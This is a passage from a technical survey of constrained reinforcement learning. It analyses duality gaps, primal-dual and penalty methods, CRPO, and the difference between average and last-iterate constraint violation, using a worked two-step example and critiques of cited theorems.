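The same policy also closes a fraction α of the gap in reward, and the subproblem's solution must do at least as well on the penalised objective. Each update therefore shrinks the gap by a fraction α, apart from an error of order α² and the solver's error. Repeated updates bring the last iterate within ε of the best feasible reward.

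Every outer iterate stays within τ of the threshold, because the solver's solution must meet the shifted constraint. The inner steps may produce policies with higher costs, which matters if measuring those costs requires running the policies on a real machine.

Unlike Jia and Grimmer's method, this one doesn't need a feasible start. If the first policy violates the constraint by more than τ, plain descent on the constraint function reduces the violation to τ, since there is no infeasible local minimum to stop it. The method also works on problems that have no KKT point, such as maximising x subject to x² ≤ 0. There the iterates approach x = √τ, where the violation is τ.

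### Rates and the remaining violation

The abstract by Fatkhullin and colleagues gives a rate of 1/ε³ for functions with kinks and 1/ε for smooth ones, and says that the methods need no constraint qualification. The faster rate comes with further conditions:

| Functions | Extra condition | Evaluations needed, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| may have kinks | none | 1/ε³ |
| smooth | none | 1/ε² |
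| smooth | a policy with margin θ below the threshold | 1/(θε) |
| smooth | known optimal reward | 1/ε |
| smooth | strong duality and an upper bound Λ on the multiplier | Λ/ε |

Strong duality means that the constrained problem and its multiplier version have the same optimal value. It holds for any linear programme with a solution, so it holds for a tabular CMDP without further assumptions. The developer still has to supply Λ. In the two-step example with memory, any Λ of at least 2.5 works.

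The last two rows use a different algorithm, a bundle-level method, which replaces both functions with straight-line approximations and moves to the nearest point where these predict enough progress. Without a shift, this can fail on a nonconvex function. Fatkhullin and colleagues minimise 1 − cos(πx) between −0.95 and 0.95, where the minimum is at 0. If the unshifted method starts at 0.891 or above, it jumps to −0.95 and then alternates forever between the two ends of the interval, where the function is largest. Requiring less progress per step prevents this.

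All of these rates are far better than the 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε⁷ for reaching approximate KKT points, and the result is a global solution. But the constants can be large, because the number of outer updates grows with D²/m², and m is small when coverage is poor. If only a fraction ν of episodes start after a first action of 1, then m is at most ν, because at q = 0 changing p₁ affects only those episodes. Cutting ν from 10% to 1% can make the bound a hundred times larger.

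The guarantee allows a violation of up to ε, so ε must be small compared with the threshold, as with approximate KKT points. A developer who can't accept any violation can train with the threshold d − ε, provided some policy meets it. In the example with memory, a margin of 0.01 lowers the best reward from 0.5 to 0.475.

The analysis also assumes exact values and gradients. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) work from sampled episodes instead. Their task is to visit as many different situations as possible under a constraint. Their method adds a quadratic penalty for violations and takes ordinary gradient steps. Under strong duality, the last policy is within ε of the best objective and violates the constraint by at most ε, both on average over the randomness of training. The bound on the number of episodes grows as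 1/ε⁶, though they expect the true requirement to be lower.

### What invertibility requires

A policy's occupancy measure determines its action probabilities only in states the policy visits. In an unvisited state, the formula for recovering the policy divides zero by zero. In the two-step example, every p₁ gives the same occupancy measure when q = 0, so Φ is not invertible there and m = 0. The path to a safe policy is also discontinuous, because from q = 0 and p₁ = 0, even the smallest move towards the occupancy measure of "always 1" requires p₁ to jump from 0 to 1.

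Invertibility requires more coverage than gradient dominance does. Covering the states that the safest policy visits is enough for gradient dominance of cost, but invertibility requires a positive lower bound on visits to every state, as Ying and colleagues note for policies with separate action probabilities for each state.

The usual softmax table isn't invertible either, because adding the same number to all the scores in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wolf and colleagues fix one score per state at zero and keep the others within a bounded range, and they prove that the map from scores to probabilities is then invertible. But if the best policy is deterministic in some states, the softmax must bring probabilities within ε of 0 or 1, where its slope is also of order ε. That makes m of order ε, so a bound proportional to 1/(m²ε) grows to order 1/ε³.

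Fatkhullin and colleagues relax invertibility in two ways. First, Φ may be one-to-one only near each point, as long as small moves towards the optimal occupancy measure stay in that neighbourhood. Second, they say it is enough to have a generalised inverse, which assigns to each occupancy measure the smallest parameter vector that comes closest to producing it. This second condition seems too weak as stated. If a policy depends only on the sum of two parameters, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same policy, but the generalised inverse always returns (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (1, 0), the path in the proof would then begin with a jump, and the bound on its length would fail. The proof requires only that small changes in the occupancy measure can be made through proportionally small changes in the current parameters. In this example they can, by changing both parameters equally.

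### Neural policies

A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so it can't always change its behaviour in one state without changing it elsewhere. The original two-step example is an extreme case, with one parameter for all three states. Some versions in between fail too:

| Second action depends on | Training episodes | Infeasible local minimum of cost | Best feasible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
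| nothing (same p at both steps) | ordinary | p = 0 | 0.110 |
| the step number only | ordinary | both probabilities 0 | 0.110 |
| the first action | ordinary | q = 0, p₀ = 0, p₁ < 0.6 | 0.5 |
| the first action | 10% start after action 1 | none | 0.5 |

In the second row, the policy has a separate probability for each step and reaches both steps in every episode, so more exploration wouldn't help. The trap exists because the policy must use the same probability after action 0 as after action 1.

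For neural policies, the global guarantees rest on assumptions that nobody has verified for a realistic network. Ying and colleagues assume that the network can represent every stochastic policy and that Φ is one-to-one near every parameter setting. These conditions are hard to satisfy together. To represent every policy, a network needs at least as many weights as there are free action probabilities. If it has more, Φ can't be one-to-one, because no continuous map from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one is. A large network could meet only the weaker requirement above, that adjusting the weights can always produce any small change in behaviour, and even that fails where units stop responding or the softmax saturates.

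Their own experiment illustrates the gap. An agent navigates a 200 × 200 grid with five actions, which makes 160,000 free probabilities. If the network takes the two coordinates as input, its two layers of 64 units have about 4,700 weights. It still learned a high-reward route close to the demonstrated one. (The theorem would in any case bound only the violation averaged over training.)

Continuous control has one well-understood case of hidden convexity. Fatkhullin and colleagues show that designing a linear controller for a linear system with quadratic costs is hidden convex if certain matrices stay bounded. The map that makes the problem convex involves the unknown optimal controller, but the algorithm doesn't need the map. The result relies on the special form of the system and doesn't extend to a neural controller for a walking robot.

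Wolf and colleagues tested their penalty method both inside and outside their theory, against a tuned version of Ying and colleagues' primal-dual method. The figures give the share of late training checkpoints that violated the constraint by at most 0.01:

| Task | Covered by the theorem | Penalty method | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | yes | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart with a pole, continuous states | no | 94.5% | 53.3% |

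The penalty method did about as well on the cart as on the grid, so its performance there didn't depend on the proof's conditions. But the cart experiment covered one task with five random seeds, and Wolf and colleagues present it as practical evidence beyond the scope of their theorem. For a neural policy on a new task, a developer would have to check coverage directly, for example by starting episodes in rarely visited states and testing whether the policy behaves safely there.

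## Zero duality gap: equal optimal values and the policy actually obtained

CMDPs have strong duality even without good coverage of the states, because of the linear structure behind hidden convexity. This means that the constrained problem and its dual, the problem of choosing the best multiplier, have equal optimal values. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved this for general stochastic policies, and its abstract also reports convergence to the optimal solution.

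A zero duality gap doesn't guarantee a safe policy. A developer also needs an algorithm that finds the optimal multiplier, and the policy trained at that multiplier has to be feasible. That policy can be infeasible even when the gap is zero and the multiplier is known exactly.

### The theorem and its proof

For a fixed multiplier, the dual function is the highest value that the Lagrangian can take:

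D(λ) = max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ]

A feasible policy incurs no penalty, so D(λ) is at least the best feasible reward for every λ ≥ 0. The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes D(λ), and the duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best feasible reward. D is convex in λ even if the returns are nonconvex in the policy, because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ. With one constraint, the dual problem is to minimize a convex function of a single number.

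Paternain and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, the Slater condition holds and every stochastic policy is allowed.

The proof shows that the best feasible reward, v(d), is a concave function of the threshold d. Given the best policies for two thresholds, any weighted average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy. The reward and cost returns are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the third policy has the averaged reward and the averaged cost. The best reward at the averaged threshold is therefore at least the averaged reward, as concavity requires.

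Because v is concave, some straight line touches it at d and never goes below it elsewhere. The slope of this line is the optimal multiplier λ*, which the Slater condition keeps finite. Since v never rises above the line, a policy's reward can exceed v(d) by at most λ* per unit of cost above d. The Lagrangian at λ* therefore never exceeds v(d), so the duality gap is zero.

### The gap when both steps share p

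In the two-step example with memory, v(d) = 2.5d for thresholds up to 0.4, so λ* is the slope, 2.5. At d = 0.2, the best feasible reward and the dual value are both 0.5.

Without memory, both steps share the same p, and the Lagrangian is

1 − p − λ(0.2 + 1.2p − 1.6p²)

The Lagrangian's second derivative in p is 3.2λ, which is positive, so its maximum is at an endpoint. It equals 1 − 0.2λ at p = 0 and 0.2λ at p = 1. The larger of these two values is smallest at λ = 2.5, where both are 0.5. The best feasible reward is 0.110, so the duality gap is 0.5 − 0.110 = 0.390.

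| Threshold d | Best reward, shared p | Best reward, with memory | Dual value, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.174 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With shared p, v isn't concave because it rises slowly to 0.25 as the threshold approaches 0.4, then jumps to 1 when p = 0 becomes feasible. The dual value follows the straight line above this curve. It depends only on the policies that maximise the Lagrangian, which are "always 0" and "always 1" in both classes, so it is the same for both. Only the class with memory contains a policy that combines these two policies.

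### Parametrised policies

Paternain and colleagues extend the theorem to networks that can imitate any policy closely. They call a parametrisation ε-universal if, for every policy, some θ gives action probabilities whose absolute differences from that policy's sum to at most ε in every state. Theorem 2 then bounds the dual value D_θ* of the parametrised problem. If P* is the best feasible reward over all policies,

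P* ≥ D_θ* ≥ P* − (B_R + λ_ε B_C) ε/(1 − γ)

B_R and B_C bound the reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier after the threshold is tightened by B_C ε/(1 − γ).

The proof appears to lose a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when it converts occupancy measures, which it normalises to sum to 1, back into returns. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it steps off a platform, the constraint never binds, and every policy in the class steps off with probability at least 0.0005 per step. Then ε is 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the best return falls from 100 to 95.3. This loss of 4.7 exceeds the stated error term, which is 0.1, but not the term with the extra factor, which is 10. A good enough network still has a small error, but on long tasks it has to be much better than the stated bound implies.

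The theorem compares the dual value with the best reward of any policy, including those the network can't express. In the two-step example with shared p, both are 0.5, but the best feasible policy in the class earns only 0.110. If ε is small, the class contains a nearly optimal feasible policy, because it can approximate the best policy for a slightly tighter threshold. With shared p, the closest approximation to "repeat the first action" is p = 0.5, which is wrong half the time in both second-step states, so ε is 1. Tightening a threshold of 0.2 by that much leaves no feasible policy, so λ_ε is infinite and the lower bound is vacuous.

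Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most parametrisations in use are not universal, because the network usually outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a policy can't choose at random between swerving left and right without sometimes driving straight ahead.

Their experiment varies the parametrisation. An agent must reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. With a separate table entry for each position and exact maximisation of the Lagrangian, the duality gap effectively vanished. Grouping positions made the gap larger, and with very coarse groups the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

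### An optimal multiplier can leave the policy undetermined

Paternain and colleagues analyse dual descent, which trains a policy to maximise the Lagrangian at the current λ, measures the policy's cost, raises or lowers λ accordingly, and repeats. Theorem 3 assumes that each round of training gets within a fixed δ of the global maximum. It bounds the number of updates until D(λ) is close to its minimum, but it doesn't bound the cost of the policy at that point.

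In the two-step example, with exact maximisation, a step size of 0.4 and a start at λ = 0, the multiplier rises by 0.08 per update until it passes its optimal value of 2.5. It then alternates between 2.48 and 2.56, which keeps the dual value within 0.012 of its optimum of 0.5. The policy, however, alternates between p = 0, whose cost of 0.4 is twice the permitted amount, and p = 1, whose cost is 0.

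(The assumption of a fixed δ also excludes the trap at p = 0. A gradient method stuck there at λ = 10 has a Lagrangian of −1, when the maximum is 2, and the shortfall grows with λ.)

A zero gap doesn't solve this problem. With memory, every policy that always repeats its first action maximises the Lagrangian at λ = 2.5, whatever the probability q that the first action is 1. Such a policy has cost 0.4(1 − q), so it is unsafe when q < 0.5. The best feasible policy, q = 0.5, is one of the maximisers, but the Lagrangian has the same value at the unsafe policy q = 0.

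*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It is optimal for the agent to choose between its available actions by coin toss, and it then spends a third of its time in each place.

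The Lagrangian weights time at the base by 1 and time in each region by that region's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. The optimal multipliers are both 1, but every policy then maximises the Lagrangian, so knowing them does not help determine what the agent should do.

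Such ties are common. The Lagrangian at a fixed λ is an unconstrained problem, so it always has a deterministic solution. When the gap is zero, an optimal constrained policy also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. If the CMDP has only stochastic solutions, as is often the case, at least one deterministic policy therefore ties with them at λ* but does not solve the constrained problem.

### Why training leaves the KKT point

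With shared p, the constrained optimum, p = 0.890, is not among the maximisers of the Lagrangian at λ = 2.5. The Lagrangian there is 0.110, while its maximum is 0.5. But p = 0.890 is a KKT point with λ = 0.606, so small simultaneous updates of p and λ might settle there.

Let x and y be small deviations of p and λ from the KKT point. If both variables follow their gradients, then to first order

dx/dt = 1.940x + 1.649y

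dy/dt = −1.649x

The coefficient 1.940 is the second derivative of the Lagrangian in p, 3.2 × 0.606. This system has trace 1.940 and determinant 1.649² = 2.72. Both are positive, so both eigenvalues, 0.970 ± 1.334i, have positive real parts. Any deviation spirals outwards and grows almost a hundredfold with each turn. Changing the two learning rates multiplies each equation by a positive number, which leaves the trace and determinant positive, so no choice of learning rates makes the point attracting.

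The trace has this sign because the Lagrangian is convex in p at λ = 0.606, so the KKT point is its minimum in p and gradient ascent moves away from it. RCPO is designed to find a saddle point, where p would have to maximise the Lagrangian. No global saddle point exists when the duality gap is positive.

Subtracting a quadratic penalty (β/2)(J_C − d)² from the Lagrangian near the KKT point changes the trace to 1.940 − 2.72β. The trace becomes negative once β exceeds 0.71, and the point then attracts nearby iterates. Closing the duality gap requires β of at least 38.5, because the penalised value at p = 0 has to fall below 0.110. An exact solver would then return the right policy, but gradient ascent started at p = 0 would stay there, because p = 0 is a local maximum under any penalty weight.

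*AL-CoLe* (2025) applies the augmented (penalised) Lagrangian to supervised learning. It shows that, under its assumptions, the solution of the constrained training problem minimises the augmented Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers and, with high probability, violates the constraints on new data by no more than the sampling error. This result is also about exact minimisers.

### Updating the multiplier after deployment

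Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose adding the multiplier λ to the policy's input and training one network to maximise the Lagrangian for many values of λ, instead of looking for a single policy. In deployment, the system keeps measuring its constraint and updating λ, and the network responds to the current value. The multiplier therefore tracks how far the system has fallen short of the constraint so far.

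Their Theorem 1 assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, rewards are bounded, measurements are unbiased and maximisation is exact at every λ. The long-run average then satisfies the constraint with probability one, and the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size for λ and B bounds the size of the constraint signal. The guarantee covers the trajectory as a whole and does not apply to the policy in use at any given moment.

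The method works in the two-step example even when both steps share p. With one update per episode, the system alternates between "always 0" and "always 1", and its average reward approaches 0.5 at an average cost of 0.2. No single safe value of p gives an average reward above 0.110. Adding λ to the input in effect enlarges the policy class.

The average cost can take many episodes to become safe. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start deployment at λ = 0. With a step size of 0.4, each of the first 32 episodes then has a cost of 0.4, and the average is 0.264 after 100 episodes and 0.206 after 1,000. Starting at λ = 2.56 instead keeps the average at or below 0.2 from the first episode, so a developer who has already estimated the multiplier should start from it. With either starting value, every second episode is eventually certain to have a cost of 0.4, which matters if different people are exposed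 to different episodes.

In a larger version of the monitoring task, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. An ordinary primal-dual method also meets such constraints on average if it keeps learning in deployment, but it reacts slowly. In the small monitoring example, one multiplier passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000 because it had to relearn its behaviour at each switch. The augmented policy had already learned both behaviours and switched at once.

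The remedy fails if training has left the network in the trap, where it outputs p = 0 even for large λ. The multiplier then rises throughout deployment, but the cost stays at 0.4.

### When the dual does determine a safe policy

Ties between maximisers appear as kinks in the dual function. In the two-step example with memory, the slope of D is −0.2 just below λ = 2.5, because "always 0" violates the constraint by 0.2, and +0.2 just above it, because "always 1" satisfies the constraint with 0.2 to spare. If D had no kink at its minimum, its slope there would be zero, and every maximiser would have a cost of exactly 0.2.

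In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) use this idea to bound constraint violations in supervised learning. They assume that the objective is strongly convex in the predictor's outputs, though not in the network's weights, so the ideal solution is unique. If the network can approximate every predictor to within ν, every minimiser of the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers has constraint values within a constant times √ν of the ideal ones. Reducing the violation tenfold may therefore require a ν one hundred times smaller.

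This proof doesn't apply to CMDPs, where reward is linear in the occupancy measure and so never strongly concave. It also doesn't cover the intermediate policies produced during training. In a fairness experiment by Elenter and colleagues, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations after accuracy had settled.

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) drop the convexity assumption in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*. They show that without it, dual information determines only an average of constraint values over several near-optimal predictors. Their "closure-realization gap" is the distance between such averages and the constraint values that optimal predictors actually achieve. The gap is zero if the dual function is differentiable. Otherwise, it limits how close to feasibility their method is guaranteed to get, however much data it has.

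In a CMDP, a developer can remove the kink in the dual function by rewarding randomness in the policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add τ times the entropy to the objective, which gives the Lagrangian a unique maximiser for every multiplier λ. They prove that if the dual value at λ is within Δ of the optimum, the policy that maximises the regularised Lagrangian at λ violates the constraint by at most a constant times √(Δ/τ). They assume the Slater condition but not coverage.

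In the two-step example with memory, the entropy term selects the right policy, but a small τ makes the cost very sensitive to λ:

| τ | Reward at the best λ | Cost at the best λ | Cost if λ is 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.207 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.239 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.393 |

With τ = 0.01, a 4% error in the multiplier nearly doubles the cost. A large τ gives a more dependable policy but somewhat less reward.

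Uniqueness also depends on the policy class. Lu and colleagues prove their results for policies with separate probabilities in each state, and for log-linear policies whose features approximate the value functions very closely. When all states share the same p and τ = 0.1, the regularised Lagrangian at λ = 2.5 still has two maximisers, very close to 0 and 1.

### Deterministic policies and uncertain models

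Many robots use deterministic policies, which can't choose actions at random, though the best policy in a finite problem may need to. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, prove that the gap is still zero if the state is continuous and no single state ever has positive probability. Noise in the state then supplies the randomness. For example, if the two-step policy with memory also received a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at each step, it could take action 0 first whenever the number was below 0.5 and then repeat its first action. This deterministic rule has a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 0.5.

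Rozada and colleagues point out that recovering the policy from the multiplier remains difficult. They add quadratic regularisers for the action and the multiplier, and prove that the final policy violates the constraint by at most ε if the regularised action values are concave in the action. If making these values concave requires extra regularisation, part of the permitted violation doesn't shrink with more training. Concavity is plausible for linear systems with quadratic costs, but it isn't a reasonable assumption for a walking robot, where a slightly longer step and a slightly shorter one may both be better than the one in between.

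The duality theorem may not apply when a developer trains a policy to be robust to errors in the model of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the policy has to do well under the worst transition probabilities in a given range. The duality gap in this example is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a point. When the worst case depends on the policy, the returns are no longer linear in a single occupancy measure, so the argument that v is concave fails.

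### Spurious saddle points in offline training

Offline training learns from a fixed dataset, which is useful when experimenting would be dangerous. Some offline methods search for a saddle point of the linear programme's Lagrangian. The Lagrangian has a multiplier for the safety constraint, and a value function provides the multipliers for the rule that arrivals at each state must match visits. These methods can search only within chosen classes of functions.

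*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) shows that such a search can end at a spurious saddle point even when the classes contain an optimal policy, its occupancy measure and the optimal value functions. In one of the paper's examples, the only available value function is the optimal one. This function doesn't penalise a supposed occupancy measure whose visits to one state don't match the arrivals there, which means no policy can produce it. The policy extracted from that measure earns 5/8, while the optimum is 1. The safety constraint in this example is always satisfied, so the failure reduces reward but not safety.

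Ko and colleagues rule out spurious saddle points by assuming the Slater condition and a richer class of value functions. For every policy under consideration, the class must contain both the policy's reward value function and certain weighted sums of its reward and constraint value functions. Every saddle point then gives an optimal feasible policy. They call the assumption strong but standard, and leave open whether a weaker one would be enough.

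The algorithm's average cost was below the limit on all eight simulated robot tasks. On two, though, the cost varied so much that one standard deviation above the average was well over the limit. The rewards were also low, averaging 0.30 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.52 for imitating the safe runs in the dataset. On one task with a four-legged robot, both reward and cost were zero.

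## Convergence rates for averages, mixtures and the final policy

Primal-dual training can alternate between a safe policy and an unsafe one even when the duality gap is zero and the multiplier is close to its optimum. Many convergence rates for these methods therefore bound only the average violation over a training run. Developers usually deploy the final policy, whose violation can be much larger than the average.

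### Ways to measure violation

Let v_k = J_C(θ_k) − d be the violation of the k-th of K policies, where d is the threshold. It is negative when the policy's cost is below d. Suppose training in the two-step example alternates between p = 0, with a cost of 0.4, and p = 1, with a cost of 0. With d = 0.2, half the policies violate the threshold by 0.2.

| Quantity | Formula | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
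| Signed average | (1/K) Σ v_k | 0 |
| Average of positive parts | (1/K) Σ max(v_k, 0) | 0.1 |
| Violation of the mixture | same as the signed average | 0 |
| Violation of a randomly chosen policy | v_k for a random k | 0.2 or −0.2, equally likely |
| Smallest violation | min v_k | −0.2, with a reward of 0 |
| Violation of the last iterate | v_K | 0.2 or −0.2, depending on when training stops |

In a signed average, safe policies cancel out unsafe ones, so a bound on it doesn't limit how many policies are badly unsafe. A bound on the average of the positive parts does, because positive parts can't cancel. If that average is at most 0.01, at most 5% of the policies can exceed the threshold by 0.2 or more.

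Some theorems bound the expected cost of a policy drawn at random from the run. This is again the signed average, because the expectation is taken over the draw. A bound on the best iterate is useful only if one policy has both a low cost and a high reward, and no policy in the alternating run has both.

### When a mixture is a real remedy

A CMDP constraint averages over episodes, so a mixture that draws a new policy for each episode satisfies it in the same sense as a single stochastic policy does. In the two-step example, the mixture produces the same episodes as the best policy with memory (reward 0.5, cost 0.2), so it is no more dangerous than that policy.

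The remedy works if harm adds up over episodes, as with a limit on average energy use, and the system draws a new policy for each episode. If a developer instead draws one policy and installs it permanently on a robot, there is a 50% chance that every episode will have a cost of 0.4.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, raise this danger and also object that a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy. With one constraint, the storage problem can be partly solved, because some mixture of just two of the stored policies earns at least the average reward at no more than the average cost. The developer can find this mixture by plotting each policy as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The average lies in the region these points span, and the point directly above it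 on the region's upper edge is a mixture of at most two policies. The developer must measure reward and cost accurately for every candidate.

Averaging the parameters of neural policies is not a substitute. In the two-step example, the average of p = 0 and p = 1 is p = 0.5, whose cost of 0.6 is three times the threshold. Averaging can also fail when two networks compute the same function, because if their hidden units are in a different order, the network with the averaged weights generally computes something else.

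### CRPO: switching between reward and cost

Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, avoid the multiplier altogether. Each iteration of their algorithm estimates the cost of the current policy and then does one of two things:

- If the estimate is at most d + η, the algorithm records the policy as a candidate and takes one step to increase reward.
- If the estimate is higher, the algorithm takes one step to reduce cost.

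Here η is a small tolerance. With several constraints, the second kind of step reduces any one of the violated constraints. At the end, CRPO outputs a candidate drawn uniformly at random.

The analysis uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a softmax table, the cost-reducing step lowers each action's score in a state in proportion to the action's expected future cost, however rarely the policy visits that state. In the two-step example with memory, poor coverage therefore no longer traps the policy, which learns to repeat action 1 even if it almost never takes that action first. The method still needs accurate cost estimates for rarely visited states, so some data has to come from them.

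Theorem 1 covers softmax tables from any starting policy. After T updates, with high probability, the expected reward gap and the expected violation of the output are both at most a constant times

√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the bound takes four times as many updates. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and a constant of 1, getting the bound down to 1 takes ten billion updates. Each update also needs on the order of T steps of critic training, so reaching tolerance ε takes about 1/ε⁴ steps in total.

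The proof has to show that the algorithm records enough good candidates. Roughly, it tracks the distance between the current policy and the best feasible one, measured by KL divergence. If the current policy violates the constraint by more than η, the best feasible policy has a lower cost, so a cost-reducing step brings the two closer. The initial distance is finite, which limits the number of such steps.

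Xu and colleagues bound the expected violation over the random draw, but their argument also bounds the violation of every candidate. CRPO records a policy only if its estimated cost is at most d + η, so each candidate exceeds the threshold by at most η plus the estimation error. Only the reward guarantee is an average. A developer could therefore output the candidate with the highest estimated reward and keep the same limit on violation.

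When both steps share p, the outcome depends on the starting value of p. With plain gradient steps of 0.05 and η = 0.01, a run from p = 1 moves to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. At 0.85 the cost is 0.264, so the next step raises p to 0.926. The policy then hovers around the KKT point at 0.890. But from p = 0, every CRPO step pushes p down to reduce cost, and the algorithm never records a candidate. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case because the policy class is incomplete.

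**Neural policies.** Theorem 2 covers a network with one hidden layer of m units and fixed output weights. It adds an error that more training doesn't remove, proportional to

(1 − γ)^(−2.5) m^(−1/8)

up to a logarithmic factor. Cutting this error tenfold takes a network 100 million times as wide. With m = 128 and γ = 0.99 the expression is about 54,500, while a cost of at most 1 per step can't add up to more than 100. The bound is informative only if the unknown constant is below about 0.002.

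The theorem's violation bound also seems to be missing a factor of m. A candidate may exceed the threshold by η, which the theorem sets to a multiple of m/((1 − γ)√T) plus the width error, but the stated bound has 1/((1 − γ)√T) without the m. If m belongs in the bound, a wider network also needs many more updates.

On two simulated control tasks with two constraints each, CRPO kept costs very close to their limits. With a primal-dual method that used a tuned step size, costs swung above and below the limits and reward was lower. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 units, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to them, but the experiments support switching immediately instead of waiting for a multiplier to adjust.

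### Policy-class bias as a floor on violation

*Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) returns to primal-dual training and allows any parametrised policy that meets its assumptions. An inner loop estimates the natural gradient with a momentum method. The systematic error in this estimate shrinks exponentially with the length of the loop, so a short loop is enough. For the best earlier method, the total number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴. Here it grows as 1/ε², which matches the known lower bound in ε. The total also grows as (1 − γ)^(−7), which is 10¹⁴ for γ = 0.99.

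With c for the Slater margin, Theorem 1 guarantees that

E[(1/K) Σ v_k] ≤ (1 − γ) c √ε_bias + ε

This bounds a signed average, and the algorithm outputs all K parameter vectors. The first term is a floor that further training doesn't lower, and halving it requires cutting ε_bias to a quarter of its value. ε_bias measures how poorly the policy class can represent the ideal update. Ideally, the natural gradient update changes each action's probability at each state in line with its advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average action. If the parameters can't make those changes separately, some squared error remains, and ε_bias is an upper bound on that error.

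The floor comes from the cap on the multiplier. An average violation of x can raise the best reward by at most λ* x, where λ* is the optimal multiplier, but the penalty for it at the cap is λ_max x. The violation therefore lowers the Lagrangian by at least (λ_max − λ*)x, and it can persist only if the policy-class error is at least that large. Mondal and Aggarwal set λ_max to twice the largest possible λ*, which gives the factor (1 − γ)c.

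When λ_max is large, a smaller Slater margin leaves the floor roughly unchanged. It lowers the floor in the formula if ε_bias is held fixed, but it also raises λ_max, and ε_bias grows because it has to cover every multiplier up to λ_max.

In the two-step example with shared p, the ideal updates conflict, and a single parameter can't follow both. At p = 0.5, choosing action 1 over action 0 at the second step adds 0.6 to the cost after a first action of 0, but removes 1 from the cost after a first action of 1. A version of the bound for two undiscounted steps has a floor of at least 1.1, but no policy in the class exceeds the threshold by more than 0.425, so the theorem rules out no policy in the class.

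The theorem also assumes that the policy class is Fisher non-degenerate, meaning that every small change in the parameters changes the action probabilities by at least some minimum amount. If p is a sigmoid of θ, the assumption fails as p approaches 0 or 1. It also fails for a standard network that outputs a softmax score for every action because, as with a softmax table, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Mondal and Aggarwal point to a known family of policies that satisfies the assumption, but many neural policies in use don't belong to it.

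### Tightening the threshold

Tightening the threshold can cancel a violation of up to ε in a single policy, and it also works for averages. If training uses the threshold d − κ and the average cost exceeds that threshold by at most κ, the average cost is at most d. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022) combine this idea with natural policy gradients in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and report zero violation for general policy classes with a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁴.

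The tightened problem must still have a strictly feasible policy, so κ has to be smaller than the Slater margin c. It also shouldn't be close to c, because the remaining margin is c − κ and the bound on the multiplier grows as 1/(c − κ).

Tightening the limit from d to d − κ lowers the best reward by at most a fraction κ/c of the difference in reward between the best feasible policy and the policy that provides the margin. This is because mixing the two with weights 1 − κ/c and κ/c brings the cost down to d − κ. In the two-step example with memory, c is 0.2, and κ = 0.05 lowers the best reward from 0.5 to 0.375. With shared p, the floor of 1.1 is larger than the margin of 0.2, so no amount of tightening can cover it.

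Tightening the threshold doesn't make the individual policies safe. With exact maximisation and a threshold tightened from 0.2 to 0.15, training still alternates between p = 0 and p = 1, but p = 0 occurs only 37.5% of the time. The average cost is 0.15, which is below the original threshold, but each policy with p = 0 still has a cost of 0.4.

### Guarantees for the last iterate

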